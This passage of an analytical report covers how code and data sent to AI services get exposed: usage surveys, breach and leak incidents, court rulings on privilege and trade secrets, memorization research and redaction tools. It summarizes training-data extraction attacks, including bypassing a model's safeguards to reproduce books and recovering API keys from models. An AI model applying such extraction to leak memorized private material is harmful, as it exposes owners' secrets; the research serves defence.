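Netskope has the most relevant data. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of AI users with personal apps fell from 78 to 47 percent, and the share with accounts managed by their organization rose from 25 to 62 percent. The number of AI users in the average organization also tripled, so for every 100 AI users at the start, the number using personal apps rose from 78 to about 141 (47 percent of 300). Netskope found the change in shares encouraging, and managed accounts do seem to have absorbed most of the new users, but there is no sign that unapproved use shrank.

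According to Netskope, the share of AI users on personal apps stopped falling around March 2026 and then rose slightly. By July, 56 percent of AI users used only managed apps, 30 percent used only personal ones and 14 percent used both. Netskope concludes that organizations have chosen to put guardrails around personal apps instead of moving everyone to managed ones. The data would fit equally well if some staff simply prefer their own tools, as Amazon's engineers did.

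Data on people who already have an approved tool are a better argument for supplying one. About 16 percent of people with a managed account also used a personal app in October 2024, 15 percent a year later and 20 percent in mid-2026. So about four in five people with an approved tool apparently did not also use a personal one, at least in the traffic Netskope can see.

However, the tool may not be the cause. A company that buys a business plan often blocks competing services at the same time, and 90 percent of organizations in Netskope's earlier report were blocking some AI apps. Employees who accept a managed account may also be those who already follow rules. A company could separate these effects by giving the tool to some teams a few months before others, leaving its blocking rules unchanged, and comparing how much each group used personal accounts. The vendors' reports don't include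 this comparison. They also don't compare companies that ban AI with similar companies that allow it, so they don't show whether bans drive employees to personal accounts.

LayerX's comparison of products has a similar weakness. LayerX found sensitive data in 3.65 percent of conversations with Microsoft 365 Copilot, which people use almost entirely through work accounts, and in 8.31 percent of conversations with the consumer version. It suggests that the lower rate reflects more controlled conditions. But people may use the two products for different work, and switching products would not necessarily change what an employee needs to paste.

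### Unapproved AI and the cost of breaches

IBM's annual breach study comes closer to measuring harm. The Ponemon Institute collects the data, and IBM, which sells security software and services, sponsors and analyzes the study. The 2026 edition covers 602 organizations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports that security incidents involving unapproved AI affected 43 percent of the sample, up from 20 percent the year before, and cost an average of $5.39 million. The average for all breaches was $4.99 million.

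Cybersecurity Dive described the 43 percent as a share of security incidents, whereas ComplexDiscovery's wording makes it a share of the sample. Either way, it is not a share of companies in general, because every organization in the study had suffered a breach. Part of the increase may come from investigators now looking for unapproved AI that they would have missed a year earlier.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) said that covert AI use and weak governance were "driving up breach costs", but company size could explain much of the $400,000 cost difference. Large companies tend to have expensive breaches and more employees who might use an unapproved tool. ComplexDiscovery also reports that 68 percent of the breached organizations had no AI governance policy, but there is no way to tell whether a policy would have protected them without the same figure for companies that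 avoided a breach.

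## Incidents and court orders that exposed material sent to AI services

Material sent to an AI service can be exposed through an employee, the provider's own storage, one of the provider's suppliers, the software that connects a model to a company's data, or a court order. The table lists at least one case of each from 2025 and 2026.

| Where it arose | Case | What was exposed | For how long | Proprietary code |
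|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Head of a US cybersecurity agency uses public ChatGPT, summer 2025 | Contracting documents | Unknown | None reported |
| Provider's storage | DeepSeek's open database, January 2025 | Over a million log entries, including chats and keys | Unknown; the entries began on January 6 | Possible, but nobody has reported checking |
| Supplier | Theft from OpenAI's supplier Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names, email addresses and account details | Indefinitely, since the attacker took a copy | No |
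| Connecting tool | Microsoft 365 Copilot, early 2026 | Emails labelled confidential | At least January 21 to mid-February | None reported |
| Connecting tool | xAI's Grok Build, July 2026 | Whole repositories | Until July 13; start date unknown | Almost certainly |
| Court order | *The New York Times* against OpenAI, 2025 | Chats and API content that OpenAI would have deleted | Until September 26, 2025, and longer for some data | Very probably |

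### Uploads by employees

Samsung staff pasted source code into ChatGPT in 2023. A letter from Senator Grassley (2026) cites a Politico report that Madhu Gottumukkala put "sensitive contracting documents" into the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, when he was acting director of CISA, the US agency that defends federal computer networks. The upload set off internal security alerts and a Department of Homeland Security review, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*.

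The alerts worked, but they could not retrieve what had been sent. Deleting the chat might not have helped either, because if the account was on an individual plan, the order in the *New York Times* case probably required OpenAI to keep the conversation anyway.

Employees can also disclose material without sending a file. Law360's *Advisory Co. Says Ex-Worker Stole Client Data Via AI Notes* describes a complaint in which an advisory firm accuses a former employee of recording confidential client meetings with an unapproved AI note-taking app before joining a competitor. The allegation is unproven, but if it is true, software that monitors uploads and pasted text may not have detected the recording.

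### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security firm Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Within minutes they found a database that anyone on the internet could open and fully control without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including plain-text chat history, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported the problem.

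It is unclear how long the database was open. The oldest log entries dated from January 6, and CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* reports that Wiz found the database the same month, so the logs covered less than four weeks. But the database could have been open for longer if DeepSeek regularly deleted old entries, or for only a few days.

For ethical reasons, Wiz did little more than list the database's contents, so it did not establish how many people's chats were there or whether any included a company's source code. The database probably held some code, because programmers were using DeepSeek at the time. No one outside DeepSeek knows whether anyone else found the database before Wiz did, though criminals could presumably have found it as quickly as the researchers.

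The exposure affected only DeepSeek's hosted service. Companies that ran the open-weight R1 on their own machines had sent DeepSeek no prompts to log.

### Suppliers to OpenAI

OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, to study how customers used the website where they manage their API accounts. On November 9, 2025, Mixpanel learned that an attacker had broken into part of its systems and exported a dataset. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the dataset on November 25, and OpenAI published *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) the next day. The stolen data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and organization IDs, but it contained no prompts, outputs, passwords or API keys.

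The theft exposed no code, but the stolen list could help someone who wanted code. It identifies people with accounts on OpenAI's API site, and an attacker who cited the right organization ID might persuade one of them to hand over an API key. OpenAI warned customers to expect such phishing, but it issued no public warning in the 16 days between Mixpanel discovering the theft and sharing the data with OpenAI.

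OpenAI's first notice mentioned only API users. On December 19, OpenAI added that the theft had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to the API site. OpenAI said it had notified all of them individually in its original outreach. It has stopped using Mixpanel.

A different supplier problem followed in 2026, when attackers compromised TanStack, a collection of free software components that OpenAI used. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* reports that the attack affected the keys the company uses to sign its desktop and mobile apps. Computers check these signatures to confirm that an app comes from OpenAI. A criminal with such a key could disguise malicious software as an OpenAI app and use it to reach the code on a developer's machine. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had done this. It re-signed its apps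 and gave Mac users until June 12 to update. Customers' passwords and API keys were unaffected.

### Microsoft Copilot and confidential emails

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat can answer questions about a worker's emails and files. A company can label emails confidential and set a data-loss-prevention policy to keep Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, a fault let Copilot Chat process labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in an advisory dated February 3, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Customers had first reported the fault on January 21. Microsoft began releasing a fix in early February but had not finished by the middle of the month, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*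 (2026).

Copilot may have processed legal memos and health information, among other material, according to TechRepublic. The fault involved the Sent Items and Drafts folders, which normally hold messages their owner wrote, so the leak may have been smaller than that list suggests. Microsoft told the BBC that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see", DIGIT reported. England's National Health Service (NHS), whose IT support site carried the notice, said that patient information had not been exposed, according to a BBC report republished by Ada Derana.

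Companies had configured Microsoft's software to keep a model from processing certain emails, but the software gave them to the model anyway. This is serious for a law firm whose client has forbidden AI processing, but much less so for a company that mainly worries about rivals reading its mail. An engineer who emailed source code under a confidential label could have been affected, but none of these accounts mentions such a case.

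The administrators had set everything correctly, so rechecking the settings would not have revealed the fault. A better check is to put a harmless email with a unique phrase in each folder, label it confidential and ask Copilot about it. cereblab used a planted file to expose xAI's uploads in much the same way.

### The *New York Times* preservation order

In the spring of 2025, *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI over copyright persuaded a magistrate judge to order the company to keep ChatGPT and API output indefinitely. OpenAI would otherwise have deleted this output, usually within 30 days. The plaintiffs wanted to search it for evidence.

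According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API requests under ZDR. Team customers had bought a business plan, but the order treated their chats the same as free users' chats.

The preservation order did not apply to Enterprise or zero data retention (ZDR) customers, for different reasons. The magistrate judge clarified on May 27, 2025 that the order excluded Enterprise. OpenAI did store those customers' chats, for as long as their administrators chose, so another judge could have decided differently. ZDR customers were unaffected because a preservation order stops a company from deleting what it has, and OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers. A court might in principle order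 a provider to start recording, but that would be a much more drastic step. If a ZDR customer had used a feature that stores data, such as batch processing, the order presumably covered that data.

OpenAI's obligations under the order ended on September 26, 2025, which it announced on October 22. New chats went back to the usual deletion schedule, but at that point OpenAI still held a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because the plaintiffs continued to demand it. Conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom were exempt. OpenAI kept the rest in a separate system open only to a small legal and security team, and said it would not give the data to the *Times* or the court "at this time".

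If a programmer had sent a proprietary file through the ordinary API on June 1, 2025, OpenAI would normally have deleted its log of the request by early July. Under the order, it would still have had the file in September and may have it now. There is no sign that anyone misused the stored data. The harm is the much longer time in which a thief or another court could have obtained it.

OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit and calls it baseless, so its account of the plaintiffs' motives deserves some caution, but it has little reason to misstate which of its plans were covered.

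Most legal demands target one person's chats. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) cites a Washington Post finding that a growing number of Americans have had private chatbot conversations made public in court. Employers can also use stored chats as evidence, an option they lose if they keep none. Law360's *App Says Ex-Engineer Stole Secrets, Used AI To Plan Move* reports that the hospitality platform Dorsia alleges a former senior engineer used a company-paid Claude account to plan a move to a rival. Dorsia is using the chats as evidence, including one in which Claude allegedly warned that the engineer would be "toast" for taking confidential information along.

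### *United States v. Heppner*

Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) ruled that it does not extend to a person's conversations with a public AI service about a criminal investigation. Rakoff thought no American court had answered the question before.

Bradley Heppner was an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on possible defence arguments and later shared them with defence lawyers. FBI agents with a search warrant found, at Heppner's home, about 31 documents recording the exchanges with Claude. The government did not need Anthropic's stored copy, so zero data retention (ZDR) at Anthropic would not have kept the documents from the FBI.

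Privilege requires a communication between client and lawyer, kept confidential, for the purpose of legal advice. Rakoff found that at least two of these elements were missing:

- **Lawyer:** Claude is not one, and this alone defeated the claim.
- **Confidentiality:** Under the privacy policy that Claude's users accepted, Anthropic collected prompts and outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
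- **Purpose:** Rakoff called this a closer question. Heppner's lawyers had not suggested using Claude. Had they directed it, Claude "might arguably" have counted as a lawyer's agent.

Heppner's lawyers also argued that some of the information he entered into Claude had come from them. Rakoff replied that Heppner had waived any privilege in that information by entering it into Claude, because giving it to Anthropic was no different from telling another outsider. This may be the most worrying part of the ruling for a company, because an employee who pastes a lawyer's memo into a personal account could lose protection for the memo itself.

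Rakoff also held that the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, did not apply. He reasoned that the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted without his lawyers.

Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rightly says that some commentators overstated the ruling when they concluded that any use of AI waives privilege. Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality rested on Anthropic's consumer privacy policy, and he did not consider a business contract that forbids training and disclosure. Such a contract would probably weaken that part of the reasoning, but Claude would still not be a lawyer. Rakoff is also a trial judge, so his ruling does not bind other courts.

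Rakoff quoted a January 2026 order in the OpenAI copyright litigation, which held that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily gave a platform and that the platform "retains in the normal course" of business. Because that reasoning depends on retention, it fits an individual ChatGPT account well but applies poorly to prompts that a provider discards after answering.

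### Other courts, and material that opponents upload

Two federal courts have protected AI-assisted work in civil cases. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026) summarizes *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X* as holding that AI tools are instruments, not third parties, so using one does not automatically waive work product protection. The *Warner* court thought the opposite rule would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment", as quoted in Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*. The *Morgan* court, ruling on March 30, 2026, distinguished *Heppner* because the civil rules protect a party's own preparation as well as a lawyer's.

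These decisions conflict with *Heppner* less than Mintz's title implies, because they concern work product in civil cases, while *Heppner* was a criminal case decided on both privilege and work product. A Texas decision seems to conflict with it more directly. According to גיל (2026), in *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, the court held that privilege covered a consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute.

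Lawsuits can also expose proprietary material to AI providers, a route that company policies tend to miss. Each side must give the other relevant documents, which may include source code, and the other side may want to analyze them with AI. The *Morgan* court barred the parties from submitting confidential material to an AI service unless a contract prohibits the provider from training on it and from disclosing it beyond what the service requires. As Sterne Kessler's *AI Privilege and Discovery in View of Heppner and Morgan* notes, the court accepted that this would disadvantage people without lawyers, who may have access only to consumer tools.

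Another court barred "open-loop" AI tools for all the material exchanged in a case and required closed ones, according to *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026). Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells document-review software with AI features and so gains from such orders. Both restrictions apply only within their own cases. A company that has to hand code to an opponent should therefore ask the court for a similar order at the start, since its own agreements with AI providers do not bind the other side.

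### Reasonable measures and trade secrets

Companies protect much of their private code and data as trade secrets. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies only if its owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep" it secret and it has economic value because it is not generally known. If the information does not qualify, its owner cannot use the Act against someone who took it.

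What counts as reasonable protection depends on the circumstances. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a claim over software code proceed because the plaintiff said it required employees to sign confidentiality agreements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*. The court was ruling on whether the allegations were sufficient for the claim to proceed, so the plaintiff might still have needed to prove more later.

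One court has ruled that a person lost trade secret protection by using an AI service. On January 5, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*. Rebecca Trinidad claimed that OpenAI had taken "protocols and frameworks" that Trinidad had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. The court found that Trinidad had not alleged taking any steps to keep them secret and had voluntarily shared them with OpenAI. It applied a 1984 Supreme Court decision, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, under which people lose a trade secret by disclosing it to others who have no obligation to keep it confidential.

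Trinidad argued that OpenAI's terms give users ownership of their output. The court replied that owning information does not make it secret. Trinidad also argued that the terms were unfair and the consent to them invalid. The court considered this irrelevant because the Act's test is whether the owner protected the information, and accepting the terms showed that Trinidad had not.

IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) calls *Trinidad* the first decision to confront the issue directly. But it was an easy case, because Trinidad had no lawyer, used a consumer account and had published some of the work online, which would have damaged any claim to secrecy even without ChatGPT. The court also called the underlying story "highly improbable" and noted that other courts had dismissed similar suits by Trinidad as frivolous. A judge would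 have much more to consider in a case involving a software company with signed confidentiality agreements and a business AI subscription.

When IPWatchdog's article appeared in April, it was an open question whether an enterprise licence alone is a reasonable measure. The article argues that a licence barring training and disclosure works like a non-disclosure agreement with a consultant, which courts have long accepted. This is persuasive because *Monsanto* concerns recipients with no duty of confidentiality, and a business contract can create that duty. The *Morgan* order modestly supports the same view, since the court relied on contractual limits to protect other people's confidential documents.

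IPWatchdog nevertheless expects courts to look beyond a licence for staff training, limits on who may use the tool, and rules on what users may enter. It also warns that an opponent could point to the data Anthropic retains for abuse monitoring even under zero data retention (ZDR). That argument seems weak to me only if the contract also covers the retained copy, so a company should check that it does.

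### What law firms predict

Law firms have made much broader claims than the courts. Sheppard Mullin's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026) predicts that opponents will use *Heppner* in trade secret cases, and that a company that enters secrets into a public AI tool risks a finding that it disclosed them voluntarily. Tonk, Jain and Sharma (2026), in *AI at work*, recommend the ruling to employers worldwide as a "useful reference point", though they acknowledge that it arose in American litigation. These claims are forecasts, since Rakoff did not mention trade secrets and an American trial court's view of privilege has no authority in India, where Tonk and colleagues practise.

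Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) draws a similarly broad lesson from *Trinidad*, that using AI to create something valuable can undermine the owner's ability to protect it. That is possible, but the ruling depended on the absence of any protective measures. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026) is more careful, holding that the same information may keep its protection in a closed, contractually controlled tool and lose it in an unrestricted public one.

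Some commentators have suggested that AI might become able to reconstruct most trade secrets from public data. The law does not protect information that others can readily work out by proper means, so these secrets would lose protection even if nobody had typed them into a chatbot. According to IPWatchdog, no reported court decision had addressed this question by April 2026.

The hardest practical case is an employee who breaks the rules, such as an engineer at the payments company who pastes a secret module into a personal account. Sheppard Mullin considers the engineer's good intentions largely irrelevant. That may be right about the disclosure, but protection under the Act depends on the measures the *owner* took. Trinidad both owned the material and typed it in. The payments company, by contrast, may have trained its staff, banned personal accounts and blocked them on its network. It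 could then reasonably argue that one breach does not undo those efforts. That argument would be much weaker if the company had tolerated personal accounts for months.

Sheppard Mullin notes that courts judge an organization's protective measures as they stood at the time of the alleged misappropriation, so a policy written after a leak cannot make up for the earlier failure.

### What incident records can show

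The known cases became public largely by chance. Outside researchers happened to look at DeepSeek, officials talked to a reporter about CISA, and customers noticed Copilot's fault before Microsoft published its advisory, but OpenAI announced the Mixpanel theft itself. Breach-notification laws mostly cover personal data, so a company that loses only source code may have no duty to tell the public and has good commercial reasons not to.

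Customers would see no sign of some exposures, such as a provider's employee reading stored code, and so could not report them. If a rival later releases a similar feature, the code's owner may be unable to tell whether the feature came from a stolen prompt, a departing employee, a model trained on the material or independent work.

Incident counts also can't be turned into rates, because the total number of customers or prompts is missing. Microsoft did not say how many organizations the Copilot fault affected, and Wiz did not count the people in DeepSeek's logs. A provider with two published incidents may be safer than one with none if it has a hundred times as many customers, or if it looks harder for problems and discloses them. Ranking providers by published incidents would therefore partly penalize them for disclosure.

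The records are more useful for testing whether a particular safeguard would have helped. Zero data retention (ZDR) kept API customers' prompts out of reach of the *New York Times* order, and according to xAI it kept enterprise teams' code out of storage. It would have kept prompts out of DeepSeek's database if DeepSeek had offered it and applied it to its internal logs. But it would not have prevented the exposure of account details at Mixpanel, Copilot's handling of labelled emails, or an official's use of public ChatGPT. A company that has negotiated ZDR still needs to control accounts and test its connecting tools.

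No one has shown that a competitor obtained a company's source code through an AI provider in any of these cases. This is only weak reassurance, because such a theft would be very hard to trace. A company that wants an incident rate will have to measure its own by recording every incident and near miss, along with the number of requests its staff and agents send.

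## Experiments on memorized code and on redaction before sending

A leak through a trained model would be hard to trace, so the best evidence on whether a competitor could obtain code this way comes from experiments. The AI developer would first have to train on the code, which depends on the customer's plan and settings. The model would have to memorize the code, and the competitor would have to enter a prompt that makes the model reproduce it. The competitor would also have to recognize the output as somebody's real code, because models invent plausible code in the same style.

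### How researchers measure memorization

Training adjusts a model's parameters so that it predicts its training text better. The parameters mostly capture general patterns, such as the grammar of a programming language, but they can also encode a particular passage, which is called memorization. Memorization is verbatim if the model can reproduce the passage word for word. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage.

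*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for memorization. Researchers take 100 tokens of known training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. In code, 50 tokens is about five lines.

A model can sometimes pass this test by guessing, especially when the continuation is short. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They tested it on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written after its training ended. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages and 1.84 percent of the newer ones, so guessing could explain about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens, the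 figures were 0.74 and 0.04 percent.

A passage can also be stored in a model's parameters and still be almost impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book was likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

### Early attacks

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues looked for text that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had memorized. They had the model generate many passages and ranked them by the probability it assigned to each. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that such attacks recovered hundreds of verbatim training sequences, some rare and sensitive. Later work by Carlini's group found that memorization increases with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in the training data and the length of the prompt.

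Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that simple, repetitive prompts could make ChatGPT output training data verbatim. OpenAI had trained the model to behave as a chat assistant, which hid the memorized text without removing it.

Niu and colleagues (2023) audited GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, for personal information. Huang and colleagues (2024) blanked out credentials in public GitHub files and prompted code-completion tools to fill the gaps. They found that the tools can memorize passwords and keys that programmers leave in code.

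### Results on production models

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book nearly verbatim and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3 percent, without the researchers having to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 percent, but only after they bypassed its safeguards. GPT-4.1 needed far more attempts and stopped after 4 percent. These are the most striking results from tests on 11 in-copyright books, but most of the experiments recovered 10 percent or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

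The evidence for code is less systematic. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced details of bug fixes from well-known open-source projects. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file it came from. OpenAI published examples but did not report how often this happened, and it used another model, which already knew the answers, to search for prompts that would elicit these details.

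In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) obtained API keys from commercial systems, including one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. They found every key in public code on GitHub. They did not check whether the keys still worked.

All this material was public, and much of it exists in many copies. The results show that commercial safeguards can fail, but not that a model has ever reproduced a customer's private prompt.

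### Code that returns in a different form

A rival could benefit from an algorithm without having its exact text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Meta researchers, tested whether models reproduce what a function does using different code. The researchers compared open models before and after training on particular code, and chose functions whose logic an owner might want to protect.

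Each model received a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. A coding agent then ran the original function and the one the model wrote on about ten inputs. The researchers counted a function as memorized if at least 80 percent of the results matched, the text of the two functions differed substantially, and the earlier version of the model had failed the same test.

By this measure, the models had memorized between 0.3 and 3.4 percent of the functions. Near-verbatim copying added another 0.3 to 1.0 percent. In one case, a model completely restructured a function but kept the values the original author had hard-coded for particular cities. For the largest model, a check for similar text would have missed 92 percent of the functions that behaved like the originals.

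The later versions had also trained on other code, so some matches may reflect better programming skill rather than memorization. That explanation is hard to believe for arbitrary hard-coded values but quite plausible for a function with an obvious purpose.

### Models fine-tuned on private data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, such as a company's own code. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three open-weight models on code samples containing 100 API keys from each of five companies. When they asked the models to complete similar code, they recovered averages of 28, 30 and 44 keys out of 100. A more elaborate attack raised the averages to 35, 35 and 49.

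The rate depended heavily on the kind of key. The simple requests recovered more than half of the Google keys but at most 14 of the OpenAI keys. Attackers would also have trouble telling real keys from invented ones, because even with the better attack, only about a quarter of the plausible Google keys and about 2 percent of the plausible OpenAI keys were real.

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own code should therefore assume that anyone who can use the model may be able to recover some of that code. This matters most when employees have different security clearances or when customers can use the model.

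### Copies, model size and prompt length

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, give the clearest figures on repetition. They fine-tuned the StarCoder2 models on 20,000 Java files in three passes, then gave each model 100 tokens from a file and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 15 billion parameters.

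| Copies in the fine-tuning data | Reproduced before fine-tuning | Reproduced after | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% | 27.7 |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% | 41.7 |
| More than 3 | 30.0% | 60.9% | 30.9 |

The model could complete some passages before it was fine-tuned on these files, because Java is repetitive and similar code was probably in its original training data. The increase is therefore the better measure of what fine-tuning added.

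After its first 100 tokens, the 2,400-token authentication file from the login-bug example divides into 46 pieces of 50 tokens. If the file appears once in the fine-tuning data, the model should reproduce about 3.5 pieces (7.5 percent of 46), including one it could have completed anyway. Fine-tuning accounts for the other 2.4 pieces, or about a dozen lines. If the file appears three times, the model should reproduce about 25 pieces, 19 of them because of fine-tuning.

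These averages probably overstate the risk to an algorithm. Among passages with three copies, the model reproduced 69 percent of licence notices but only 39 percent of the passages containing program logic. The tester also supplied the correct 100 tokens before every piece, which an outsider would not have.

Longer prompts make extraction easier. For passages with more than three copies, increasing the prompt from 100 to 250 tokens raised the share the model reproduced from 61 to 89 percent. Someone who already has part of a file, such as a former employee, is therefore best placed to extract the rest.

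Larger models generally memorize more of their original training data. Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more vulnerable for fine-tuning data, but their table supports this only for passages with more than three copies. For passages with one, two or three copies, the largest model had the biggest increase.

An AI developer's main training run is different because it mixes any one file with vastly more text. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted passages into training data between 0 and 256 times and trained models on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The risk of memorization depended on how often a passage appeared relative to the size of the dataset, so a password that appeared once was less exposed in the larger dataset. The models could also forget passages that appeared only early in training. Commercial models train on far more text (15 trillion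 tokens for Llama 3), so a private file that appears once is probably very hard to extract.

Code copied across many repositories is much more exposed to memorization, even if each copy has small edits. Near-duplicates add about 0.8 times as much to memorization as exact copies, according to research that *Merlin* (2026) summarizes. AI developers routinely remove duplicates, and one experiment found that removing exact repeats cut verbatim memorization about tenfold. Removing duplicates may do less to stop a model from learning the code's logic. In the Meta study, Python functions that the model reproduced in a different form had an average of 83 close variants in the training data, with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for ordinary functions.

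However, coding agents send the same file many times, so a company's private file could appear hundreds of times in the training data if a provider trained on their sessions without removing duplicates. The experiments did not test this. A company whose plan permits training should ask how the provider handles duplicates.

Salerno and colleagues, summarizing *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), report that a code-completion model trained on people's preferences between answers memorizes much less of the preference data than of its earlier training text.

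### Why deleting logs does not undo training

If a provider deletes a prompt before using it for training, the model cannot learn from it. Deleting the prompt after training removes the stored text but doesn't change the model's parameters. The parameters have no separate entry for each document, so the provider can't simply find the prompt there and erase it. The provider can retrain the model without the prompt, which is expensive, or try "unlearning", which means further training to suppress particular information.

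A model that no longer reproduces a passage may still contain traces of it. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, the largest model reproduced 54.9 percent of older training passages before fine-tuning on new code and 23.5 percent afterward. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Sleeping Secrets* that further training can make a model reproduce passages it had seemingly forgotten.

Li and colleagues first trained small models on pairs of names and email addresses, then on unrelated text until the models recalled fewer of the addresses. They then had each model generate guesses and trained it on the most confident ones. In one test, this raised recovery of the original addresses from 42 to 63 percent, without giving the model any correct answers. The procedure did not help a model that had never seen the addresses.

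The method was much less effective on random pairings and after deliberate unlearning. Email addresses often follow a pattern based on the person's name, so the method's success is less worrying for random API keys. It still shows that a model's failure to answer is poor evidence that the information is gone.

### Scanning and redaction before sending

Organizations can also remove sensitive material before it reaches a provider. A basic secret scanner uses simple rules to find strings that look like credentials. This works for many keys because they have a fixed length, a known prefix and a restricted set of characters. An ordinary password has none of these features, so a scanner has to use the surrounding text to recognize it.

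On April 22, 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that labels each token as ordinary text or as one of eight kinds of sensitive information. These include names, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords and API keys. Other software can then mask or replace the labeled text. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, so the unredacted text need not leave the machine.

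In the model card, OpenAI (2026) reports tests on several datasets. Recall is the share of sensitive tokens the filter caught, and precision is the share of flagged tokens that were sensitive.

| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data in artificial text, several languages | 98.0% | 94.0% |
| Credentials in code | 96.5% | 74.7% |
| Artificial legal and medical questions, before fine-tuning | 79.5% | 41.4% |

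At these rates, if a codebase contained 1,000 tokens belonging to real credentials, the filter would miss 35 of them and wrongly flag about 327 other tokens. The missed tokens may be useless to a thief if each comes from a different key, but they could also make up one or two complete keys.

The filter did much worse when the surrounding text didn't identify a string as secret. In artificial English sentences, it caught 71 percent of secret tokens when words such as "my password is" came before them, but only 36 percent when the secret stood alone. Configuration files usually put a descriptive name beside each password, but coding agents also send the output of failed commands, which may contain passwords without such names.

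Precision on legal and medical questions is poor partly because the dataset counts only the questioner's details as personal. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised both measures to about 96 percent. An organization should therefore test the filter on its own material and fine-tune it if necessary. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version, but warns that the model does not guarantee anonymization. It recommends human review in sensitive fields such as medicine and law, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) also notes.

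The model card reports on detection but not on how much redaction harms a coding model's answers. The harm probably depends on the task. Masking a database password should not affect most bug fixes, but it would hide the fault if the password itself were wrong. OpenAI says the filter may also remove harmless strings, such as hashes and sample credentials, that a programmer may need help with. Using the same placeholder each time a value appears would at least preserve the information that two values match.

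Sam-Bodden's finding that compressed code led to as many fixes as whole files suggests that models can do without a lot of the text. The experiment didn't remove material because it was sensitive, so it is only indirect evidence about redaction. A company could measure any loss from redaction directly by giving a model 50 bugs it has already fixed, with and without redaction, and comparing how many solutions pass the tests.

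The filter also has to check what agents send, not only what employees type.

### Why renaming leaves the algorithm visible

Privacy Filter has no category for a valuable algorithm, and it would be hard to create one, since the same line of code may be a trade secret in one company and a textbook exercise in another. Some developers instead rename functions and variables before sending code. Suppose the payments company has this invented rule for blocking suspicious payments:

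```python
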